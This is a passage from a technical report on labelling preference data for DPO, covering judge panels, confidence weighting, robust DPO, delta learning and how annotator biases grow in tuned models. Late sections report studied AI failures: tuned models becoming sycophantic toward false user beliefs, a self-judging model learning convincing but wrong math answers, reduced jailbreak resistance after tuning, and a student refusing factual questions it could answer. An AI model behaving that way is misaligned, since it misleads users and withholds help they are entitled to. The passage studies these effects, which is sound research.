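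For preference data, *The Fellowship of the LLMs* (Arif, Farid and colleagues, 2025) compared a single judge with a jury and a debate between models. GPT-4o as the single judge gave more consistent results across the paper's datasets.

Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable than they look. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. A company that keeps only unanimous labels should therefore measure their accuracy on the calibration set. Hossain and colleagues also tried voting rules that discount judges with shared errors. They used a small set of trusted labels to choose a rule for each of eight factuality datasets, and plain majority voting was the best choice for all eight.

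It may be better to give each judge the tasks it is good at. The method in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) adds a judge only if it improves on the current judges' predictions on labelled data. A judge that helps on only one type of example gets only those examples. On LLMBar, the test with misleading answers, the method reached 73.3% accuracy with 3.5 calls per pair, compared with 66.9% for all seven judges together and 68.2% for the best single judge. On Chatbot Arena votes, it kept one judge, whose accuracy of 62.6% was slightly above the full panel's 61.9%.

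Their costs are hard to apply to the company's case because they treat every language-model call as equally expensive, for models ranging from 7 billion to 284 billion parameters. But the idea itself is easy to use. If the calibration set shows that the cheap annotator fails mainly on coding questions, the company can send all of those straight to the strong one without paying for the cheap call first.

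### Sending pairs to people

Some pairs may be worth a human label. HyPER, a method by Miranda and colleagues described in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), divides a dataset between human and model annotators. It predicts how well a reward model would do if trained on each of several mixtures, and uses the predictions to decide which pairs to send to people. The experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several responses, so they don't show whether the method helps a student tuned with DPO. *Who Should We Listen to More?* applies a related idea directly to DPO, training on human labels for selected pairs and a model's probabilities for all the others.

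The company can't correct many labels this way. At $2.20 per label, $2,000 buys about 900 human labels, or 0.9% of the dataset. Even if every human label were correct and replaced a coin-flip label, overall accuracy would rise by less than half a percentage point. Upgrading from GPT-6 Sol to Opus 5.5 would cost only $1,000, though the company would have to test whether Opus is more accurate on its pairs.

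Human labels are more useful when they guide the labelling of other pairs. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tests it on a set that people have verified. It then finds new pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or scored with low confidence, so each human label influences which data the developers collect next. People are also the better choice where a few wrong labels could do serious harm, such as on medical or safety questions, especially if the calibration set shows that all the annotator models make the same mistake.

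### Pairs that nobody labels confidently

Some pairs will still be below every threshold after escalation. The company can look for the reason in the calibration set, which contains similar pairs with three human labels each. If people split 2–1 on most of those, the company can drop such pairs without losing much, because a 55%-accurate label carries 1% of the signal of a perfect one.

If people agree 3–0 on most of these pairs, the annotator models are missing something people can see. Dropping these pairs would remove cases the student could learn from. A stronger model is worth trying on a sample, and if it also fails, the company can pay for human labels on the most important tasks.

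Replacing a near-tied pair may cost less than getting more judgments on it. The company can generate a few more responses to the same prompt and pair the best with a clearly worse one, which even the cheap annotator can judge more easily. At Luna's prices, four more 500-token responses cost about a tenth of a cent, a tenth of the cost of having Sol judge the original pair in both orders. The student learns a coarser distinction from the new pair, so this works better for prompts where it still makes obvious mistakes.

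## Training well on a weak annotator's labels

The standard DPO loss treats a label that is no better than a guess the same as one that is nearly certain. A developer who has only a weak annotator can give doubtful pairs less weight, adjust the loss for the share of labels expected to be wrong, or skip the annotator and build pairs from models of known strength.

### Weighting pairs by confidence

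Afzali and colleagues call their method confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO). A small trained scorer labels each pair, and the size of its score difference sets the pair's weight:

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s_c - s_r) - 0.5\big)$$

Here $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response always has the higher score, so the logistic function gives a number between 0.5 and 1, and the weight runs from 0 to 1. In DPO, the weight multiplies each pair's loss:

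$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CW-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[C \,\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Two pairs from the paper show how much the weights vary. One user asked which foods curb the appetite. The scorer scored a response listing salads, whole grains, beans and nuts about 8.3 higher than one about water and exercise, so the pair's weight was 0.9995. Another user asked for good Pixar films, and both responses named some. Their scores differed by about 0.03, which gives a weight of 0.016. The first pair counts about 60 times as much as the second. The human labels contradicted the scorer on both pairs, but the disagreement on the Pixar pair has almost no effect on the student.

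If $p$ is the probability that a label is right, the weight equals $2p-1$, which is also the average signal in a label from the comparison of weak and strong annotators. This weight is the best choice under that simple model. For labels with weights $w_i$ and accuracies $a_i$, the signal adds up to $\sum w_i(2a_i-1)$ and the noise grows as $\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is highest when each weight is proportional to $2a_i-1$.

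Suppose the company's cheap annotator is right on 80% of its 40,000 most confident pairs and 55% of the other 60,000. With equal weights, its labels carry as much signal as 9,000 perfect ones. Keeping only the confident pairs raises this to 14,400, and weighting all the pairs raises it to 15,000. So weighting should do only slightly better than a well-chosen filter, but it doesn't require the company to find the right threshold.

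The weight depends only on $p$, so a prompted judge's probability can supply it too. Alternatively, $p$ can be used as a soft label. At the start of DPO, a soft label of 80–20 gives the same gradient as a hard label with a weight of 0.6. The soft label's gradient then falls to zero when the student's implicit preference for the chosen response reaches 80%, while the weighted hard label keeps increasing that preference by smaller and smaller amounts.

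### What the weighting experiments found

Afzali and colleagues trained annotators with at most half a billion parameters on 30% of the human labels in each dataset. The annotators then labelled the remaining 70% for much larger students. The figures are the percentages of test prompts on which the student earned a higher reward after preference tuning than after fine-tuning alone.

| Student and data | Original labels | Tao and Li's method | CW-DPO |
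|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, conversations | 56.9 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| OPT-13B, summaries | 57.0 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| OPT-13B, UltraFeedback | 61.3 | 63.4 | 63.1 |
| OPT-13B, average | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, conversations | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, summaries | 64.2 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, UltraFeedback | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, average | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |

The original labels come from humans, except on UltraFeedback, where they come from GPT-4's scores. CW-DPO had the best average for both students, but it lost to one of the alternatives in three of the six comparisons. Each figure comes from a single training run graded by a reward model. When the researchers split the test prompts into three parts, the results typically varied by 1 to 5 points between parts, not counting variation between training runs. CW-DPO also had the highest average win rate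 with GPT-4 as evaluator, at 56% for OPT-13B and 83% for Qwen. Tao and Li's method came second for both students, at 54% and 81%, and the original labels came last, at 53% and 78%.

CW-DPO also uses a different annotator from Tao and Li's method, a trained scorer instead of a tuned policy, and the scorer agreed with people far more often in these experiments. Some of CW-DPO's gain over Tao and Li's method in the table may therefore come from better labels rather than from the weights.

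A cleaner test keeps the scorer's labels and changes only how many pairs the student is trained on. These results are for conversations, with pairs dropped in order of confidence.

| Pairs kept | OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.9 | 63.2 |
| Most confident 75% | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| Most confident 50% | 67.5 | 68.4 |
| Most confident 30% | 67.7 | 71.3 |
| All, with human labels | 64.4 | 61.8 |

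Both students improved at every step, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single comparison. It is unclear why they improved. The confident labels are probably more accurate, but the confident pairs also have wider gaps between responses, and a student might learn more from such pairs whoever labels them. Training on human labels for the same 30% would separate the two explanations.

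The paper also compares weighting with filtering, but the results don't show which is better because they seem to come from different batches of experiments. The paper reports that weighting beats filtering, with 69.9 against 67.7 for OPT-1.3B and 75.2 against 71.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. But human labels gave 71.5 and 71.1 in the weighting batch, and only 64.4 and 61.8 in the filtering batch. Compared with human labels from the same batch, filtering scored 3.3 and 9.5 points higher, while weighting scored 1.6 points lower for OPT-1.3B and 4.1 points higher for Qwen2.5-7B. Filtering also cuts training by 70%, which makes it a reasonable first choice.

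The claim that CW-DPO with 20% of the human labels beats DPO with all of them is weak for a similar reason. The difference is only 0.6 percentage points (70.3% against 69.7%).

The shape of the weight seemed to matter. Using $\sigma(s_c - s_r)$ itself as the weight, which gives toss-ups 0.5, lowered the average for Qwen2.5-7B from 72.7% to 69.4%. That fits the signal calculation, in which a toss-up should get zero weight.

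Weighting can't help with mistakes the annotator makes confidently. In one pair, the user wanted to get away with not paying taxes, and both responses were about downloading something instead. The scorer gave its choice a weight of 0.9999, though the human labeller had chosen the other response. Weighting didn't make up for the annotator's weakness in online DPO either. With CW-DPO, the student beat its baseline on 55.1% of conversation prompts, slightly less often than with Tao and Li's method and far less often than with an external reward model.

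### How label noise lowers the win rate

Weighting needs a confidence for every label, but often a developer knows only the overall error rate. It then helps to know how much that rate harms the trained model. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled test of this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They collected published error rates for people, prompted judges and reward models, and found that most fell between 20% and 40%. They then used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to define the correct labels, corrupted a chosen share of them, from 5% to 50%, and trained a 770-million-parameter student on the resulting labels with DPO.

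Additional label errors hurt the student more when the error rate was already high. Ten more points of error lowered its win rate against its starting model by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The student still won more than half the time at a 45% error rate, but at 50% tuning made it worse. Switching to a better annotator should therefore help much more if it cuts the error rate from 45% to 35% than if it cuts it from 20% to 10%.

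Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of labeling error. One flipped labels at random. The other two made mistakes more likely on close pairs, either by making the choice partly random or by adding noise to the reward. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm. This seems to conflict with Tao and Li, who found that random flips hurt the student far more than OPT-125M's mistakes at the same rate.

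The two results may be compatible, because the simulated mistakes were less concentrated on close pairs than OPT-125M's were. If response gaps follow a normal distribution, an annotator with noisy rewards and a 40% error rate keeps about 31% of the quality signal, compared with 20% under random flips. OPT-125M kept 81% at almost the same error rate. At a 20% error rate, the simulated annotators differ more, keeping 81% of the signal with noisy rewards and 60% with random flips, but noise affects the win rate less in that range. This experiment therefore doesn't show that only the overall error rate matters.

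Stronger regularization didn't reduce the damage. Raising $\beta$, which holds the student closer to its starting point, sometimes increased it. Raising the dropout rate, which switches off a larger random part of the network at each training step, clearly made it worse. Filtering by confidence did help with some kinds of error.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If labels flip at random and the developer knows how often, it can adjust the loss to account for the flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive such a loss in *Provably Robust DPO*. Let $L$ be the DPO loss on a pair with the correct label, and $L'$ the loss with the label reversed. The developer's label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, but the developer can compute the loss for both that label and its reverse, and combine the two with factors $a$ and $b$.

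When the label is correct, the combination is $aL + bL'$. When the label has flipped, it is $aL' + bL$. The average is

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]L + \big[\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)b\big]L'$$

For this to equal $L$, the first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives $a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ and $b = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, so the robust loss is

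$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{as given}} - \varepsilon\, L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the vegetable example, training had made response A twice as likely and B half as likely. The DPO loss was then 0.626 with A as the chosen response and 0.765 with B. Suppose A is the correct choice and 20% of labels flip. The robust loss is 0.580 when the label is correct and 0.811 when it has flipped. Its average, with weights of 80% and 20%, is 0.626, which equals the DPO loss with clean labels.

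The correction changes little at the start of training, when it only multiplies every update by the same number. It matters later, because plain DPO gives more weight to a flipped label as the student learns to contradict it. Consider many similar pairs on which the student's implicit preference for the better response has reached 90%. With clean labels, the remaining push towards that response is 0.1. If 20% of labels flip, the average push under DPO is

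$$0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = -0.1$$

so training pulls the student back, and its preference settles at 80%. The robust loss adds $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, here 0.33, to the push from every label. The average becomes $0.8 \times 0.43 - 0.2 \times 1.23 = 0.1$, as it was with clean labels.

An older method, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss where robust DPO subtracts it. This amounts to giving every pair the same soft label, such as 80–20. The student becomes less confident, and in the same example its preference would settle at 68%.

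Robust DPO removes the bias that flips cause, but it can't recover the information they destroy. Chowdhury and colleagues show that at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, it needs roughly $\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 11 times as many at 35%. The same factors set the exchange rate between cheap and strong labels, so robust DPO doesn't make cheap labels better value for money.

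Their main test used GPT-2 Large, an old model with under a billion parameters, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier defined the correct labels, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with plain DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. The recovery is impressive, but the task was easy and the flips were exactly the kind the loss is designed to handle.

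Robust DPO's advantage was smaller on Anthropic's conversations, with an assumed flip rate of 10%. Robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51.2% over the fine-tuned starting model, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

### When the flip rate is wrong or the flips aren't random

If the developer assumes a flip rate of $\varepsilon'$ and the real rate is $\varepsilon$, the robust loss behaves on average like plain DPO with a flip rate of

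$$\frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{1 - 2\varepsilon'}$$

Assuming too low a flip rate is fairly harmless. With a real rate of 35% and an assumed rate of 10%, the student trains as if 31% of the labels had flipped, which is a small improvement. Assuming too high a rate is riskier. With a real rate of 20% and an assumed rate of 35%, the formula gives an effective rate of −50%. DPO's push towards the better response normally fades as the student learns a pair, but here the average push never falls below 0.5, however strongly the student already prefers that response.

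Even with the correct rate, some of this risk remains because each stored pair has only one label. The student can lower the robust loss on a pair without limit by preferring the labelled response more and more strongly, even when the label is wrong. Developers should therefore train for few passes over the data and watch for overfitting.

Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on pairs held out of training. The company could start from the strong annotator's 20% disagreement with people. Some of that disagreement comes from people's own inconsistency, so a rate below 20% is the better guess.

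A single flip rate also fits real annotators poorly, because they make more mistakes on close pairs. Suppose again that the cheap annotator gets every clear pair right and does no better than chance on the close ones, for an overall error rate of 35%. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon' = 0.35$ would correct the clear pairs heavily, though none of their labels are wrong. The labels on the close pairs contain no signal for it to recover. The problem is worse if the mistakes favour long responses, because the loss treats the annotator's preference for length as a true preference partly hidden by noise and pushes the student further towards it.

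Afzali and colleagues tested robust DPO on labels from real annotators, with an assumed flip rate of 10%. On labels from Tao and Li's method, switching from DPO to robust DPO lowered the average from 57.9% to 55.5% for OPT-13B and left Qwen2.5-14B almost unchanged, at 74.6% compared with 74.8%. Combining robust DPO with confidence weights gave the best averages in those experiments, 62.7% and 77.3%. These are single runs, but they suggest that the weights helped more than the corrected loss.

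That makes sense if confidence identifies which labels are doubtful, since the developer can then use $1-p$ as a separate flip rate for each pair. The correction becomes unstable near 50%, where its denominator approaches zero. Multiplying by the weight $2p-1$ cancels the denominator and leaves

$$p\,L_{\text{as given}} - (1-p)\,L_{\text{reversed}}$$

This is a sensible combination in theory, but a developer should test it against plain weighting before relying on it.

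*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) presents Dr. DPO, a method that doesn't need a flip rate. Its extra parameter, $\beta'$, controls how much each pair counts during training. The default of 1.0 worked well in the paper's experiments, though other data may need a different value.

### Pairs with a known order

A developer can avoid noisy annotators by pairing responses from two models, one generally better than the other, and always marking the better model's response as chosen without comparing the two. Geng and colleagues call the idea behind this delta learning. The quality difference within a pair, the delta, can teach a student something even when neither response is better than what the student already writes.

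Preference tuning can improve a model with responses that would make it worse if it imitated them. The first experiment used UltraFeedback pairs, excluding all responses from models about as strong as the smaller of the two Llama students, or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO on the same pairs instead raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

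The larger experiment used the *Tulu 3* prompts and the *Tulu 3* student from before preference tuning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote about 265,000 chosen responses, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. The original *Tulu 3* responses came from much larger models.

| Model | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 57.5 |
| 8B student before preference tuning | 57.2 |
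| Student tuned on Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Student tuned on Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Student tuned on Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Student tuned on the *Tulu 3* pairs | 63.0 |

The student matched the *Tulu 3* result and scored about six points above the model that wrote its chosen responses. Its gains included rises from 76.0 to 83.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8 to 57.7 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Coding results were mixed.

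Models with equal average scores can still differ on individual skills. On MATH, a harder mathematics test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 63.1 and the student 31.2, so higher-quality chosen responses may explain some of that gain. The Llama pair is a cleaner example because the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored slightly below the student on GSM8K, yet tuning on its responses raised the student's score by 5.5 points.

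### Why two weak models can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. The student, the two teachers and the ideal classifier are all directions in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier is more accurate the closer it points to the ideal. Preference training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Both teachers may point far from the ideal, but the difference between them still points partly towards it. The student improves when

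$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student align with the ideal. The term $N$ is large when the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing mistakes. In many dimensions, randomly chosen errors hardly overlap, so $N$ is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

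The formula also shows why the method should work less well as students improve. With the same two teachers, the first term is about 0.096 for a student that is 80% accurate and 0.007 for one that is 95% accurate. The useful signal is about 14 times weaker for the more accurate student, and a small overlap in errors is enough to cancel it. Real models trained on similar data don't make random errors, so the proof doesn't guarantee that delta learning will work, though it explains how it can.

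### How large the gap should be

To find out which pairs of models work, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the gap between the two models' average scores widened, until the gap reached about 0.55 points, after which widening it further added nothing. The *Tulu 3* pairs followed the same pattern, which helps explain why such different recipes gave the same result.

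The quality of the chosen responses mattered until they were about as good as the student's own, after which better ones helped little. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the student, produced smaller gains than their gap predicted. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model gave larger gains than imitating responses from the 72-billion-parameter model.

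Two datasets made the student worse, and both paired very strong models, the 72-billion-parameter model with either the 32-billion or the 14-billion one. During training, the student became less likely to produce either response in a pair. The researchers suspect that this does more harm when the rejected response is much better than the student's usual work, because training then suppresses good behaviour. A developer with access to excellent models should therefore avoid pairing two of them for a weak student.

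They also checked whether an annotator would improve on the rule. GPT-4o relabelled the pairs from the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter models and agreed with the rule on 80.5% of them. The student tuned on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the student tuned on the rule's labels. The GPT-4o student scored higher on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) but lower on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses that corrects for length. Its responses were about 200 characters longer, so GPT-4o's preference for length probably explains the lower score.

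The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B, raising its score on the 11 benchmarks from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its developers' own preference data. SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a frozen copy of the student, gave 62.4 on the *Tulu 3* student, one point less than DPO.

The rule can fail on safety. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is better than the 1.5-billion-parameter version at most tasks, but it is easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the larger model resisted 49% and the smaller one 78%. The student resisted 88% before tuning on preference pairs from these two models and 62% afterwards. Tuning on the *Tulu 3* pairs also lowered its resistance, to 69%, so the prompts the two datasets share may account for much of the fall. Still, ranking these two models by size puts them in the wrong order for safety, and collecting more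 pairs from them wouldn't fix that.

The two models that generated the rule-labelled pairs in *Olmo 3* differ far more in size, at 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* also used the rule alongside an annotator rather than in place of one.

### When a stronger annotator is the better purchase

The table compares better training with better labels for the company's existing 100,000 pairs. It assumes that errors are random, that the cheap annotator has the two confidence levels described above, and that the strong annotator has the four confidence bins from the calibration set. The costs are for GPT-6 Luna and Sol with short verdicts.

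| Labels | Cost | Equivalent perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, equal weights | $50 | 9,000 |
| Cheap, weighted by confidence | $50 | 15,000 |
| Strong, equal weights | $1,000 | 36,000 |
| Strong, weighted by confidence | $1,000 | 42,600 |

Weighting is nearly free and helps both annotators, so it is worth trying with either. The strong annotator's confidences don't have to be well calibrated, since using its raw, overconfident numbers as weights would still give about 41,300. But weighted cheap labels remain far behind strong ones, and $950 is a modest price at this scale for closing the gap.

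A strong annotator is most clearly the better choice when the weak one makes systematic mistakes or can't identify its doubtful labels. Weighting doesn't help in either case, and a corrected loss may strengthen the bias. Switching only helps if the strong annotator doesn't share the bias, which the company can check on its calibration pairs.

Weighting a cheap annotator's labels makes more sense when the dataset has tens of millions of pairs, or when the data is private and can't leave the company's own machines. If the cheap annotator's mistakes fall almost entirely on close pairs, weighting and upgrading both gain little. Robust DPO has a narrower use, for labels that flip for reasons unrelated to their content, such as a data-entry fault or careless clicking, when the developer has a good estimate of how often this happens.

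Delta learning needs prompts but no existing preference pairs. At the price listed earlier for Gemma 3 4B, generating two responses to each of 100,000 prompts would cost about $12, assuming the average response length in the Qwen data. The company would need one model roughly as good as its 8-billion-parameter student and another that is clearly worse. Two such models are easy to find for mathematics, code and general knowledge, where larger models in a family are usually better. These are also areas where a small annotator may not recognise a correct answer.

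Training well on weak labels is much harder when the student is already better than the other models the developer can afford to run. The student can supply the chosen responses itself, but the gain may be small. When Geng and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses with those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, the 8B model's average score rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. Model size also doesn't indicate which response better fits a company's tone or refund policy. Labelling for those preferences requires an annotator that can follow a written description of them or has learned them from people. The company could reasonably combine both kinds of label, as the *Olmo 3* team did, using rule-labelled pairs for general skills and the strong annotator's labels for the preferences specific to its product.

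## How an annotator's faults pass into the tuned model

Whichever annotator the company chooses, some of its mistakes will be systematic, perhaps favouring longer answers or agreement with the user. Tuning can turn a slight bias in the labels into a much stronger one in the tuned model, partly because a preference pair records which response is better but not how much of a desirable quality is enough.

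### Three bold headings preferred to two

Geng and colleagues tested this with an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. They trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses they had prepared with set numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
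| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

The student already wrote more than three headings per response, so training it to imitate three-heading responses lowered its count. DPO on pairs where a three-heading response was preferred to a two-heading one raised the count to 81.1, and the student turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO on pairs with equal heading counts barely changed the student's count, so DPO alone doesn't produce the effect.

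The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. Every pair favoured the response with the extra heading and none penalised too many headings, so training kept increasing the number of headings well beyond anything in the data. An annotator that always picked the longer of two short responses would give the student the same kind of signal about length.

### How a slight lean grows

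Real annotators lean less consistently than that. Suppose an annotator adds $c$ to the log-odds of any response that contains a list. Take two responses that are otherwise equally good, $y_1$ with a list and $y_0$ without. Their rewards differ by $c$, and the reward formula behind DPO then gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_0 \mid x)} = e^{c/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)}$$

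Tuning multiplies the student's odds of writing the list by $e^{c/\beta}$, a factor that Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) also derive in *BA-DPO*. With the common value $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is ten times the annotator's bias. The table shows the effect on a student that used lists half the time before tuning.

| How often the annotator picks the list, at equal quality | $c$ | Student's use of lists after tuning |
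|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 60% |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% |

The student would reach these values if it solved the DPO objective exactly. Ordinary training stops before that point, and more training brings the student closer. Random label flips don't have this effect, since they can only make $c$ smaller. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 would limit the 55% annotator's student to 60%, but would also weaken the effect of everything useful in the labels.

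Ferrara and colleagues tested the growth of bias by giving 60 simulated annotators a bias of known size. Each response ended with a signature, and the annotators favoured certain first names by about 1.0 in log-odds on average, so they picked responses signed with those names in roughly 70% of otherwise even comparisons. After DPO, the probability that a half-billion-parameter student gave to names coded as women's rose from 0.50 to 0.96. For names coded as Black, it rose from 0.52 to 0.99, even though a third of the annotators leaned the other way. An 8-billion-parameter student changed about as much.

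Agreement with the user can grow in the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a user states a false belief and the reward slightly favours going along with it. In the notation used here, a small bias changes the student's rate of agreement by roughly

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{c}{\beta}$$

where $p$ is the rate before tuning. Take $c = 0.02$, which corresponds to an annotator that picks the agreeing response 50.5% of the time. A student that agreed with half of the false claims would now agree with 55%, while one that agreed with 2% would reach only 2.4%. A student that is sure of its facts is fairly safe from a small bias, and one that wavers isn't.

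Tuning can also make the student more likely to agree even when corrections have a higher average reward. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses have 0 and the rest have 2. The average reward is then 1 for corrections and 0.2 for agreeing responses. But the exact solution multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is $e^{10}$ for a correction and $e^{20}$ for an agreeing response with a reward of 2. A student that started out evenly split between correcting and agreeing would end up agreeing almost every time. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the student's behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

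### Bias in the labels and bias in the student

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that measure both the bias in an annotator's labels and the change in the student. Trained scorers of three sizes each ranked five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt formed a pair. The researchers then tuned Gemma-2-9B with DPO on each scorer's pairs. The first two columns of figures exclude pairs in which both responses were equal on the feature being measured.

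| Scorer | Chosen response longer | Chosen response has more bold text | Change in student's length | Change in student's bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 55% | 65% | +16% | +43% |
| 7 billion parameters | 63% | 67% | +22% | +26% |
| 70 billion parameters | 51% | 67% | +26% | +33% |

All three students' responses became longer and bolder. The largest scorer's student lengthened the most, even though that scorer chose the longer response in about half of the pairs. This may be because a count of pairs doesn't measure how much longer the chosen responses were. A preference for bold, detailed answers would also lengthen the student's responses indirectly, since such answers tend to be long. When corrections to the 7-billion-parameter scorer cut the share of longer chosen responses to about 41%, its student's responses stayed within 3% of their original length, which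 suggests that an even split would have lengthened them.

Two biases of similar strength in the labels can also affect the student's output very differently. In MultiPref, a collection of human preferences, annotators favored longer responses (log-odds of 0.99) about as strongly as formatted ones (0.98). Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO on these labels lengthened their smaller student's responses from 289 to 385 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs. The student still learned some of the formatting preference, since its implicit reward predicted the annotators' choices 6.6 points better on pairs that differed in formatting than on pairs that didn't. A student can therefore learn a bias that doesn't show in its ordinary output.

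The annotators in that experiment were people, but a prompted judge can also make a student's answers longer. GPT-4o did so when it replaced Geng and colleagues' size rule.

### Plausible wrong answers

If a weak annotator can't work out the correct answer to a question, or doesn't try, it has to judge responses by how convincing they look, and the student then learns to write convincing responses.

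In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou used the true answers as labels instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's approval hardly changed, so the rise in approval without a gain in accuracy came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

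Accuracy was this low because Zhou stopped the model from writing out its reasoning when it answered. The gap between the judge's approval and the student's accuracy may be smaller for more accurate students, because only wrong answers can earn undeserved approval. If a student answers a share $a$ of questions correctly, the gap can be at most $1-a$. For a similar student that reasoned first and was right 84% of the time, it was about 9 points. The danger is greatest on tasks the student usually gets wrong, which are often the tasks a developer most wants to improve.

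The judge could have done much better, since the same model solved about 93% of the problems when working alone. When the prompt told it to recompute the answer while looking at the response, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the response, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false approval can't exceed its own error rate. For mathematics and other questions with one right answer, the company should therefore have its annotator write down an answer before it sees either response. An annotator that fails most of the problems will gain little from this.

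A judge that rejects correct answers can do as much damage as one that accepts wrong answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B was trained through reinforcement learning to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and a 9-billion-parameter judge determined which answers were rewarded. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the student answered correctly. The judge, set to a strict threshold, rejected eleven of those twelve answers. After training, Yue and Vance tested the student on former-state capitals that were not in the training questions, and it refused 98% of those it had answered correctly before training. It had retained the knowledge, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when they blocked the words "I don't know".

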